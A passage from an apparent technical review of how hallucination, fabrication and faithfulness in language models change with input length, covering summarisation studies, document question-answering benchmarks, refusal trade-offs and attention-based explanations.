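| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
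| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.69 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

GPT-4o mini's overall faithfulness fell the most when it wrote longer summaries, but the loss was spread through the summary, and the drop at the end was slightly smaller than in its short ones. Mistral's long summaries scored higher for faithfulness than its short ones, and the drop at the end nearly disappeared. Less faithful endings were thus common at both lengths, but the effect of writing more on overall faithfulness depended on the model.

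The short summaries test the effect of source length more cleanly, because the requested length stayed the same. As the source grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the average score stayed at 0.73 for Llama and rose for the other three models, for example from 0.74 to 0.80 for Qwen. The metric favours longer sources, so the true trend may be flat or even slightly downward, but there is no sign of a large drop over this range.

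### Why the end might be worse

The drop may occur because summaries put the most important and best-supported material first. If so, human summaries should also get worse towards the end. Yang and colleagues tested this on news articles of about 2,000 tokens with unusually long reference summaries. The human summaries' scores dipped around the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part. This ordering does not seem to explain the whole drop, although the test covered only one model and one dataset.

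The researchers next divided the source and the summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the average weight for the last sentence was nearly four times that for the first or middle one, while in Mistral the three were similar. The researchers infer that models hallucinate more when they attend more to text they have already generated.

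This evidence is only correlational. Llama and Mistral differ in their training as well as in their attention patterns, and the study did not alter the attention weights to see whether the errors changed. A model also has much more of its own text to attend to by its last sentence than at the start, so some shift in attention is to be expected whether or not it causes errors. Mistral's short summaries still scored lowest at the end for seven of the eight source lengths, so either its attention behaves differently in short summaries or something else causes the drop.

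Another possible explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can generate reliably. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biographies that GPT-4o wrote without any source, so its results concern factuality. When the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of facts that the paper's checker could confirm fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. Assuming 20 facts per 100 words, that is an increase from about one error per biography to nine or ten.

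They then tested three causes:

- An early error might lead to later ones. The researchers falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after a correct first sentence.
- A long stretch of preceding text might itself cause errors. The accuracy of a 200-word section on the person's career stayed near 92.5% whether about 100 or more than 400 words on another topic came before it.
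- The model might exhaust the facts it knows well. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model divided 400 words between two topics than when it spent all 400 on one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main cause. Image descriptions show a similar pattern. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found that models tend to mention invented objects late in a description. The invented objects came earlier when the researchers cropped the image, or described part of it in the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases the model had less left to describe, so length alone could not explain the errors.

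It is less clear that this explanation applies to summaries, where the source supplies the facts. If a shortage of material caused the late errors, they should decrease when the source gets longer but the summary does not, because an 8,000-token source offers far more material for 150 words than a 1,000-token one. In Yang and colleagues' short summaries, the drop at the end shrank with longer sources only for Qwen, from 6.5 to 4.3 points. It grew for GPT-4o mini (9.3 to 10.3), Llama (3.0 to 12.8) and Mistral (−2.0 to 6.5). These figures give the explanation little support, though they are noisy and a model may run out of obvious points long before it runs out of source material.

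Part of the drop may also come from how it was measured. Belem and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tend to end with one or two general "takeaway" points. Checkers that work passage by passage can score such broad statements too low. Yang and colleagues relied on automatic scores, so human annotation of the final sentences would show how much of the drop is real.

### Four attempted remedies

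Yang and colleagues tried four ways of improving the endings, using Wikipedia sources of 7,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline. The first was to summarise the source in chunks and merge the results. The second, MInference, speeds up the processing of long inputs by skipping some attention calculations. The third, LongWriter, is a version of Llama trained further on long outputs. The fourth, AdaCAD, changes how the model picks each token so that the supplied text has more influence when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

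| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.743 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Chunk and merge | 0.770 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.760 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.765 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.798 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

AdaCAD raised scores in the earlier parts of summaries, while the last fifth scored the same as the baseline's. Its sensitivity therefore got worse, because sensitivity compares the ending with the average of the earlier parts. LongWriter scored lowest, at 0.63, in the fourth fifth, which lowers that average and makes its ending look better by comparison. LongWriter's summaries also averaged 3,291 words, about four times as long as Llama's, so comparing the two models' scores doesn't control for length.

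Merging chunk summaries gave by far the best ending here, but Wan and colleagues found that a similar method with GPT-4o made summaries less faithful than the ordinary prompt did. In their tests, telling the model to pay special attention to the first or last documents tended to improve faithfulness to those documents, though this worked less reliably for documents in the middle.

### Book-length sources

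A book of 100,000 words is more than ten times as long as anything Yang and colleagues tested. Early work on summarising books did not settle how length affects faithfulness. BooookScore (2024), by Chang and colleagues, measures whether a book summary is coherent. BooookScore does not focus on faithfulness, as Wei, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CNNSum*, so a coherent summary with a false plot could score well.

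*FABLES* (2024) measured the faithfulness of model-written book summaries. To avoid paying people to read whole novels, the project recruited annotators who had already read recently published books for pleasure. They labelled 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books. Claude 3 Opus was the most faithful model, followed by GPT-4 Turbo. Apart from faithfulness, the annotators noted that summaries left out key events and characters and gave too much space to the end of the book. Because nearly all the sources were book-length, *FABLES* cannot show whether the same models would have made fewer false claims about a short story.

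*CNNSum*, the benchmark from Wei and colleagues, does vary source length, with 695 extracts from Chinese novels in four sizes from about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Human experts wrote the reference summaries with the help of language models. For the four commercial models that could handle every size, the overlap in wording between the model's summary and the expert's was 24% to 33% lower for the longest extracts than for the shortest.

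This drop in overlap does not show that hallucinations increased, because overlap also falls when a model omits an event, chooses a different one or uses other words. The longer extracts were eight times the length of the shorter ones, but the experts' word limit rose only from 500 to 600, so there was much more room for reasonable disagreement about what to include. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the overlap in wording fell by 24% between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, but a second measure, which compares the meaning of words instead of their exact form, was 65.1 at both lengths.

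*MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) checked atomic claims in summaries of documents that combine text and images, at lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most models' F1 scores fell as length increased. LongWriter-GLM4-9B's score, for example, fell from 0.62 to 0.36, though Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 0.44 to 0.52. F1 normally combines the share of a summary's claims that are correct with the share of the required content it covers, so a lower score can come from omissions, false statements or both. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) scores recall and faithfulness separately for book-length texts, which is a better design for this question.

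Few published tests measure false statements in summaries by current models at 100,000 tokens or more. The most recent large comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets, including the novels from *CNNSum*. Human raters who did not know which summaries people had written rated the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, but found the summaries by GPT and Claude more coherent. These ratings are averages over all five datasets, which also include news, legal texts, popular science and recorded talks, so they do not show whether the gap in faithfulness widens with length.

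*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, calls the way hallucinations change as sources get longer "largely unexplored". The benchmark tests detection and does not compare how often models hallucinate at each length. Researchers have more evidence at these lengths from question answering.

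## Questions about longer documents

A question with one short answer is much easier to grade than a summary. When researchers also generate the documents from known facts, they can test models at 100,000 tokens or more without human annotators. But two of the largest such tests give conflicting results on whether models fabricate more as documents get longer.

### Documents built from known facts

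*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes a benchmark called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then uses templates, with no language model, to turn the records into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same agent may close a lease, write a report and receive an evaluation, so the documents are connected as one company's files would be. A scoring program compares each answer with the database, allows for differences such as the formatting of numbers, and always gives the same answer the same score.

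Some questions test grounding in a single document ("What is the monthly rent?"). Others require the model to combine documents ("How many leases does Lessor X have?"). The rest test whether the model fabricates answers. Some of these are about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, with a name left over from the list that supplied the names in the documents. Others are about something that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct reply to these fabrication questions is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent.

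A specific answer to a probe must be made up, because the documents don't contain the fact and the model cannot have learned it in training. A wrong answer to an ordinary question could instead come from a misread lease, an arithmetic error or a needless refusal. The fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong. It has to be read alongside a grounding score, because a model that always replied "Unknown" would have a fabrication rate of zero but would be useless.

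### Fabrication rates in 35 open-weight models

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran RIKER on 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Roig tested all 35 with questions on 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with questions on 128,000 tokens, and 11 with questions on 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The study processed 172 billion tokens, nearly all input. Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, sells AI software. It made none of the models in the study, but it may gain if businesses worry more about choosing and testing models.

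The median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 points as context length grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. These figures cover all the questions, but accuracy fell most on those that require combining information from several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B, for example, answered 93% of these correctly at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 200,000. Roig does not count wrong answers to these questions as hallucinations, because a wrong total can come from faulty arithmetic or a missed document.

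Fabrication rose less than accuracy fell. The table gives the lowest rate that each model reached at any temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |
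| Granite 4.0 H Small | 43.06% | 34.44% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.35% | 28.33% | Not tested |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 models and fell for 7, and the median change was an increase of 3.8 points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, by a median of 9.6 points. The increases ranged from less than 1 point to 62 points for GLM 4.6.

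The three models at the bottom of the table, whose fabrication rates fell the most, answered only 25% to 54% of all questions correctly at both lengths. They might fabricate less on long inputs only because they reply "Unknown" more often to every question. The published figures cannot confirm this because they do not separate refusals from wrong answers on ordinary questions. GLM 4.7 is harder to explain this way. Its fabrication rate fell by about 6 points at 128,000 tokens while its accuracy hardly dropped, and the fabrication rate then more than quadrupled at 200,000.

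Roig stresses that no model fabricated on fewer than 10% of probes at 200,000 tokens, but this is weak evidence about the effect of length. Five models were below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and four of them were not tested at 200,000 because they do not support inputs that long. Of the 11 models that were tested at 200,000, 9 had already exceeded 10% at 32,000. The effect of length can be judged soundly here only by comparing each model's own rates at different lengths.

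Even those comparisons are noisy, because each length has its own documents and questions. In Roig's earlier study, Qwen3 235B's fabrication rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across four sets of questions about the same documents. In that study, Qwen3 Next 80B also fabricated on 40.9% of probes at 32,000 tokens but only 9.6% at 128,000. Roig attributes this to the small number of probes in the shortest test, which had only 110 questions of all kinds. The 2026 study used more questions and measured a rate of 7.04% for the same model. A change of a few points between lengths may therefore come from the questions, and since all the models answer the same ones, a harder set could raise many models' rates together. GLM 4.6's collapse is far too large to be explained this way, and it occurred in both studies.

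### Grounding and fabrication

At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.95% of the grounding questions correctly and fabricated on 53.04% of the probes. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.07% correctly but fabricated on only 5.75%. A benchmark with only answerable questions would have rated the two models about equally. These figures are from the temperature that gave each model its best overall accuracy, so the fabrication rates are somewhat higher than each model's lowest.

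There is no strong reason to expect a model with 90% grounding to fabricate about 10% of the time, though Roig expected this and treats any excess as surprising. The two rates are measured on different questions, and a general readiness to answer tends to raise both. A model that never abstained could have perfect grounding and a fabrication rate of 100%.

Model size is a poor predictor of how often a model fabricates. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the lowest fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens were 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Roig suspects that training explains the difference between model families, which seems plausible, though the study did not vary training.

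The two abilities can also fail together. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 had become much worse at finding facts, locating only 58% of those present, yet it still gave specific answers to most of the probes.

### No fabrications in 5,760 answers

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found the opposite. The paper's benchmark, VeyraBench, also starts from generated facts, in this case about 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. It presents them in four formats: bullet points under headings, the same lines without the markup, ordinary prose, and tables. The texts have six nominal lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models, but only Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini beyond 128,000 tokens.

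Recall questions asked for a fact stated in the text, such as the name of a star. False-premise questions included a false claim, such as a wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was right. Absent-fact questions asked for a detail missing from the text's description of something.

None of the 5,760 answers to absent-fact questions contained a fabrication. But there were far fewer different questions, because each model answered the same 20 at each length, three times in each of the four formats. If the 20 questions are a random sample of possible ones, and $p$ is the share of possible questions on which a given model would fabricate at a given length, the chance of seeing no fabrications is $(1-p)^{20}$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 14%. The result for one model at one length is therefore compatible with a rate like GLM 4.5's, but not with one like Llama 3.1 70B's.

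Recall was between 98% and 100% for every model and format up to 64,000 tokens. After that it depended heavily on the format.

| Model and length | Bullet points | Plain lines | Prose | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |

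Plain lines were the worst format for Claude Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Claude Sonnet at 512,000. Gemini stayed at 90% or above in every format. A table needs 37% more tokens than plain lines to present the same facts, so at the nominal 512,000 tokens, the plain version is only about 374,000 tokens long.

As recall fell, many of the failures were refusals. At 512,000 tokens with bullet points, Claude Sonnet missed a third of the recall questions, but in three-quarters of those cases its response was that it had insufficient information. It gave a wrong answer to about 8% of all the questions.

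On false-premise questions, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 15% to 79% at 512,000. The other models refused less often. Gemini's rate reached 35% at 256,000 tokens and then fell to 25% at 512,000, and the Qwen models reached 36% and 15% at 128,000. Models accepted the wrong figure at most 8.3% of the time for any combination of model, length and format.

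Eliav concludes that models refuse more as they approach the limit of what they can handle. The Claude models broadly fit this pattern, but failing to find facts in the text cannot be the only reason they refuse. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered nearly every recall question correctly, yet it refused 70% of the false-premise questions about the same text. Since it could evidently find facts of this kind, the form of the question probably explains much of the refusal.

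### Telling a model not to invent

Users often try to prevent fabrication with an instruction. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the drawbacks of this in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels and stories, and shortened the text to ten lengths for each of four models. They placed the facts at ten depths and gave each model quizzes of 30 questions. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some had no answer in the text.

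The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that followed from the story. The stricter prompt added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up." GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and a human checker agreed with 59 of the 60 marks checked. The table gives the scores at each model's longest input, with the standard prompt first and the stricter one second. The last column is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model did not fabricate.

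| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts | Inferences | No fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

Only GPT-5-mini changed much. It fabricated less often but also withheld many answers that the text supported, which the researchers call a "safety tax". The tax grew with length. Averaged over all lengths, the instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's score on stated facts by 6.1 points and raised its score on unanswerable questions by 15.7 points. At full length, the drop and the rise were both 17 points.

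Whether that is a good trade depends on the questions. Suppose a share $u$ of the questions has no answer in the text and the rest ask for stated facts. At full length, the stricter prompt gives GPT-5-mini more correct responses overall if

$$0.72(1-u) + 0.90u > 0.89(1-u) + 0.73u,$$

which holds when $u$ is more than one half. With the averages over all lengths, the threshold is only 28%. Both figures treat a fabrication and a withheld answer as equally bad. If a fabrication does three times as much harm, the threshold at full length falls to 25%. Someone searching a contract for clauses that may not exist might well want the stricter prompt, whereas someone looking up dates that are certainly there would do better without it.

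Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also warn that a model that refuses every question can look perfectly faithful. In one full-length quiz, they scattered ten facts mainly around the middle of the text. GPT-5-mini found none of them, even with the standard prompt, but scored 100% for avoiding fabrication.

### Why the studies disagree

Input length cannot explain why Roig found so much fabrication and Eliav found none, because both tested inputs between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Temperature is also an unlikely cause. When Roig varied it, a model's overall accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between the best and worst settings, and fabrication often changed little.

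The choice of models could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. On identical questions at 32,000 tokens, the models' lowest fabrication rates in Roig's study ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 78.27% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Three of Eliav's five models were proprietary, while Roig tested no proprietary models. But Eliav's two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, also fabricated nothing, whereas Qwen3 32B fabricated on 21% of Roig's probes. Eliav does not give the versions of the Qwen models, so they may be newer than the one Roig tested. The two studies have no model in common, and neither includes the strongest current ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

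Claude Haiku 4.5 provides a partial test, because Eliav used it, as did Ebrahimzadeh and Salili. It fabricated nothing in VeyraBench, but with the Balzac texts it fabricated on about 17% of the unanswerable questions on average, and on 22% at full length. A model that looks perfectly reliable in one test can therefore look unreliable in another. The instruction not to invent had almost no effect, so its absence from the standard prompt is unlikely to explain the difference.

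The documents and questions are a more likely explanation. In VeyraBench, a model can find the entry for a solar system and see that it lacks the requested fact. A novel has no such entry to check, and a question about a character encourages guessing. RIKER's documents contain plausible wrong answers, because the made-up names resemble real ones and a pet deposit missing from one lease may well appear in another. Roig reports a single rate for both types of probe. Separating them in the raw outputs would show whether models fabricate more about people who don't exist or about clauses missing from real leases.

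Eliav and RIKER also score answers differently. Eliav counts any refusal as a correct reply to an absent-fact question, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on those questions. Up to 64,000 tokens, the recall results rule out this explanation, because the models answered nearly every recall question and still did not fabricate. The evidence is weaker for Claude Haiku with plain lines at 128,000 tokens, where recall was only 38%. RIKER might err in the other direction if its program counted unusually worded refusals as fabrications. Researchers could check this by rescoring the raw outputs.

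The published data do not show how much the instructions matter. Neither Roig nor Eliav prints what the models were told about abstaining. RIKER's questions can include directions such as "Reply with only the number", which might discourage a model from replying "Unknown". Testing this would require running the same models on the same questions with different instructions. Eliav has released the VeyraBench texts and code, so running Roig's models on VeyraBench would be a fairly simple way to separate the effect of the models from that of the test.

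### Wrong details in regulations

A model can also find the right passage and report it with one detail wrong. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, built a benchmark for such errors called DetailBench. It draws on 172 real regulatory documents from China, the United States and the European Union, along with 150 synthetic ones. The model has to extract the rules that bear on a question, and the scoring covers five details of each rule:

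- the numerical limit (75 MPa, a unit of pressure, instead of 70 MPa)
- the unit (70 bar instead of 70 MPa)
- the scope ("all storage systems" instead of "stationary storage")
- the strength of the obligation ("should" instead of "shall")
- the condition under which the rule applies

In one example, the question was about a hydrogen storage facility operating at 75 MPa. The standard set a limit of 70 MPa, but the model wrote that pressure must not exceed 75 MPa, apparently copying the figure from the question. A reader who trusted that answer would conclude that the facility complied.

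Qwen2.5-7B got 22% of details wrong with sources of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 29% at 16,000 to 32,000, and 36% at 32,000 to 64,000. This rise is steeper than most of the changes in fabrication that Roig found, and it occurs over a shorter range. But Liu and colleagues list a context window of only 32,000 tokens for this model, so the sources in the longest group exceeded it. That group also had the fewest samples, 266 against 1,215 in the shortest. The first two groups give a cleaner comparison, though the number of documents also grew, from 1–3 to 3–8. The error rate also includes some omissions, since leaving out a condition counts as an error.

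The researchers then trained the model on pairs of answers that differed in a single detail, one correct and one wrong. This cut the error rate per detail to 8% for the shortest sources and 15% for the longest, so the rate was still nearly twice as high for the longest sources.

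## Why longer inputs lead to errors

A long source differs from a short one in several ways. The model's attention is spread over more tokens, a fact can lie deeper in the text, and more passages resemble the relevant one. Related sentences can also be much further apart than in most of the text the model saw in training. Researchers have attributed errors to each of these differences. Most of their experiments count all wrong answers together, so they better explain why a model fails to use a fact than why it invents one.

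### Attention spread over more tokens

To compute attention weights, a transformer first gives each token a score. It then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one relevant token among $N$ scores $d$ points higher than the rest, which all tie. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + N - 1}.$$

| Tokens ($N$) | Weight if $d = 10$ | Lead ($d$) needed for a weight of 73% |
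|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 73% | 10.0 |
| 32,000 | 41% | 11.4 |
| 128,000 | 15% | 12.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 14.8 |

To keep the weight $w$ steady, the lead $d$ must equal $\ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. The lead therefore has to grow with the logarithm of $N$, by about 0.7 points for each doubling of the input.

In practice, tokens' attention scores are not all equal. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that if $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ points of the relevant one, the relevant token's weight is at most $1/(1 + me^{-\Delta})$. The tokens that score closest to it take the most weight from it. A token that trails by 2 points takes as much weight as about 3,000 tokens that trail by 10.

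If dilution causes errors, accuracy should fall as the input grows around an unchanged fact, and sharpening the attention weights should restore some of it. Bansal and colleagues tested the first prediction by planting a one-line bug in a code repository and giving Qwen3 models 5 to 10,000 lines of the code around it. Accuracy fell sharply as the code grew. But more code also contains more lines that look like bugs, so the test does not isolate dilution.

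Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to search a collection of documents in its context for the one that answers a query. They also measured how much of the output of one attention layer, at about the depth where the model settles on its answer, came from the right document.

| Documents in the context | Correct picks | Right document's share of the layer's output |
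|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 (about a million tokens) | 0.2% | 0.01 |

They then trained a version that multiplies the attention scores by a factor proportional to $\log N$. With 10,000 documents, it picked correctly about 17% of the time. A conventional search system built on the same base model was correct 20% of the time, so the change closed most of the gap. This is better evidence than the falling share alone, because altering the suspected mechanism changed the result.

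Besides the dilution, other documents often scored higher than the right one. With 10,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 attention heads (parallel attention calculations) ranked the right document first for only 8% of queries. Dilution alone would have reduced the right document's weight but left its score the highest. The researchers had filled the collection with documents chosen to resemble the right ones, so a larger collection contained more near matches as well as more text.

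The formula also leaves out much of what real models have. This small model has 28 layers with 16 heads each, and later layers can use the output of earlier ones. A relevant passage usually has many tokens, and a model can learn in training to score them far above the rest. Some designs are also built to sharpen attention as inputs grow, including the Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that a logarithmic factor suits this purpose, because with a weaker one the representations of all the tokens converge, and with a stronger one the tokens stop exchanging information.

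Large models can overcome dilution on some tasks. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt with statements about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, then asked for particular values. The model answered every question correctly with anywhere from 10 facts to 7,000 (about 195,000 tokens). It also made no errors with 1,000 facts designed to be easily confused. GPT-4o scored 0% with 3,000 facts. On a harder task from Gollapudi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 95% with 500 documents to 16% with 10,000. There is good evidence that dilution limits small models, but none of these studies measured attention inside the large commercial ones.

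### Position in the source

Liu, Lin and colleagues described the best-known position effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a set of documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the answer document was near the beginning or end. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3 among the models that showed this pattern. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

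Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Chance could explain part of such small gaps, since the best of five noisy scores is nearly always higher than the worst. Most models still did slightly better at the two ends. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points.

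Twenty documents is a modest input for a current model, but several tests with longer inputs also found no dip. Zahn and Chana saw none in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, found that accuracy on a basic look-up task did not vary notably across 11 positions. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found that depth in the Balzac texts had almost no effect on how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled stated facts. But Claude Haiku 4.5's score on inferences fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered towards the end.

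The surrounding text may explain some of these differences. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt, with 50 problems per condition. They filled the rest of the prompt with other maths problems and their worked solutions, unanswered maths problems, or unrelated prose. In 64,000-token prompts filled with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Three of the four newest models, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored within 4 percentage points of their end-position results when the problem was in the middle.

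When the filler was unanswered problems, all four of the newest models did worse if the target problem was in the middle of the input, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may partly test whether a model can tell which problem to solve. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal scores, so they could still do the maths.

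*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the dip exists before training because, in a deep untrained transformer, the middle of the input influences the output less than either end does. In its experiment, the dip deepened relative to the end during the first 100 training steps. The paper calls the dip "a structural inevitability", but some fully trained models showed little or no dip in the tests above. The dip may be a built-in tendency that enough suitable training can overcome, which would fit both findings.

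### Distracting or similar material

If similar material causes errors, a long prompt full of near matches should be harder than an equally long prompt about something else. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of filler. When they moved the problem from the end to the middle of a 64,000-token prompt, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points if the filler was worked solutions and gained 2 if it was unrelated prose. The length and positions were the same, so the content of the filler must account for the difference.

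Qwen2.5-7B also lost about 30 points among unrelated prose at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, so a model can fail without similar material in its input. Bernardelle and colleagues used padding about llamas, which had little to do with the claims they tested, and it also lowered the accuracy of some models.

Chroma's study is the best-known test of distraction. The company develops retrieval tools for AI applications, so it may benefit if long prompts look unreliable. Its researchers inserted a fact into a collection of essays or scientific papers and varied only the amount of surrounding text. They first searched the collection to make sure it contained no other answer. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The researchers then added up to four distractors, such as the best advice from a college professor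 or the worst advice from the classmate.

Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the wording of the question was less similar to that of the fact. This agrees with a remark in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that attention tends to spread out in long contexts unless an obvious keyword points to the relevant passage.

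Other results from the study are harder to explain. Models had more trouble finding facts about writing among essays than facts about information retrieval, as one would expect if the facts about writing blended in. Among the scientific papers, though, the subject of the fact made little difference. All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which destroyed its logic but kept its topics, and Chroma offers no mechanism for this improvement.

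The researchers also tested models on questions about long chat histories, giving each model either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. This shows how much a user could gain by selecting the right text in advance, but the short version removes distractors, irrelevant text and length together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

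Distraction has good experimental support, and dilution helps explain why it gets worse with length. Bansal and colleagues' bound depends on the number of close competitors, and a longer document on one subject usually has more of them.

### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove distraction altogether. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler. In one task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other tasks were school maths, multiple-choice questions and programming.

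They used four arrangements. In the first, essays served as filler between the evidence and the question. In the second, blank spaces replaced the essays. In the third, the blanks came before the evidence, so the question followed the evidence directly. In the fourth, they put the filler between the evidence and the question again but masked it, so the model could not attend to it. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B lost with 30,000 tokens of filler, compared with no filler.

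| Task | Essays between | Blanks between | Blanks before | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| School maths | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Multiple choice | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Mistral 7B, the other model tested in all four arrangements, lost 8 to 34 points with masked filler. Dilution and distraction cannot have caused these losses, because the model attended to the same text as in the short prompt and only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed.

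The phrase "length alone" in the title slightly overstates the result. Llama and Mistral represent position through the distance between tokens, so if Du and colleagues had both masked the filler and put it before the evidence, the models would have computed almost exactly what they compute for a short prompt. The extra length must therefore act through distance or through the blank tokens. Both seem to matter, because performance fell when the filler was masked, which leaves only distance as a cause, and also when blanks came before the evidence, which leaves only the blanks.

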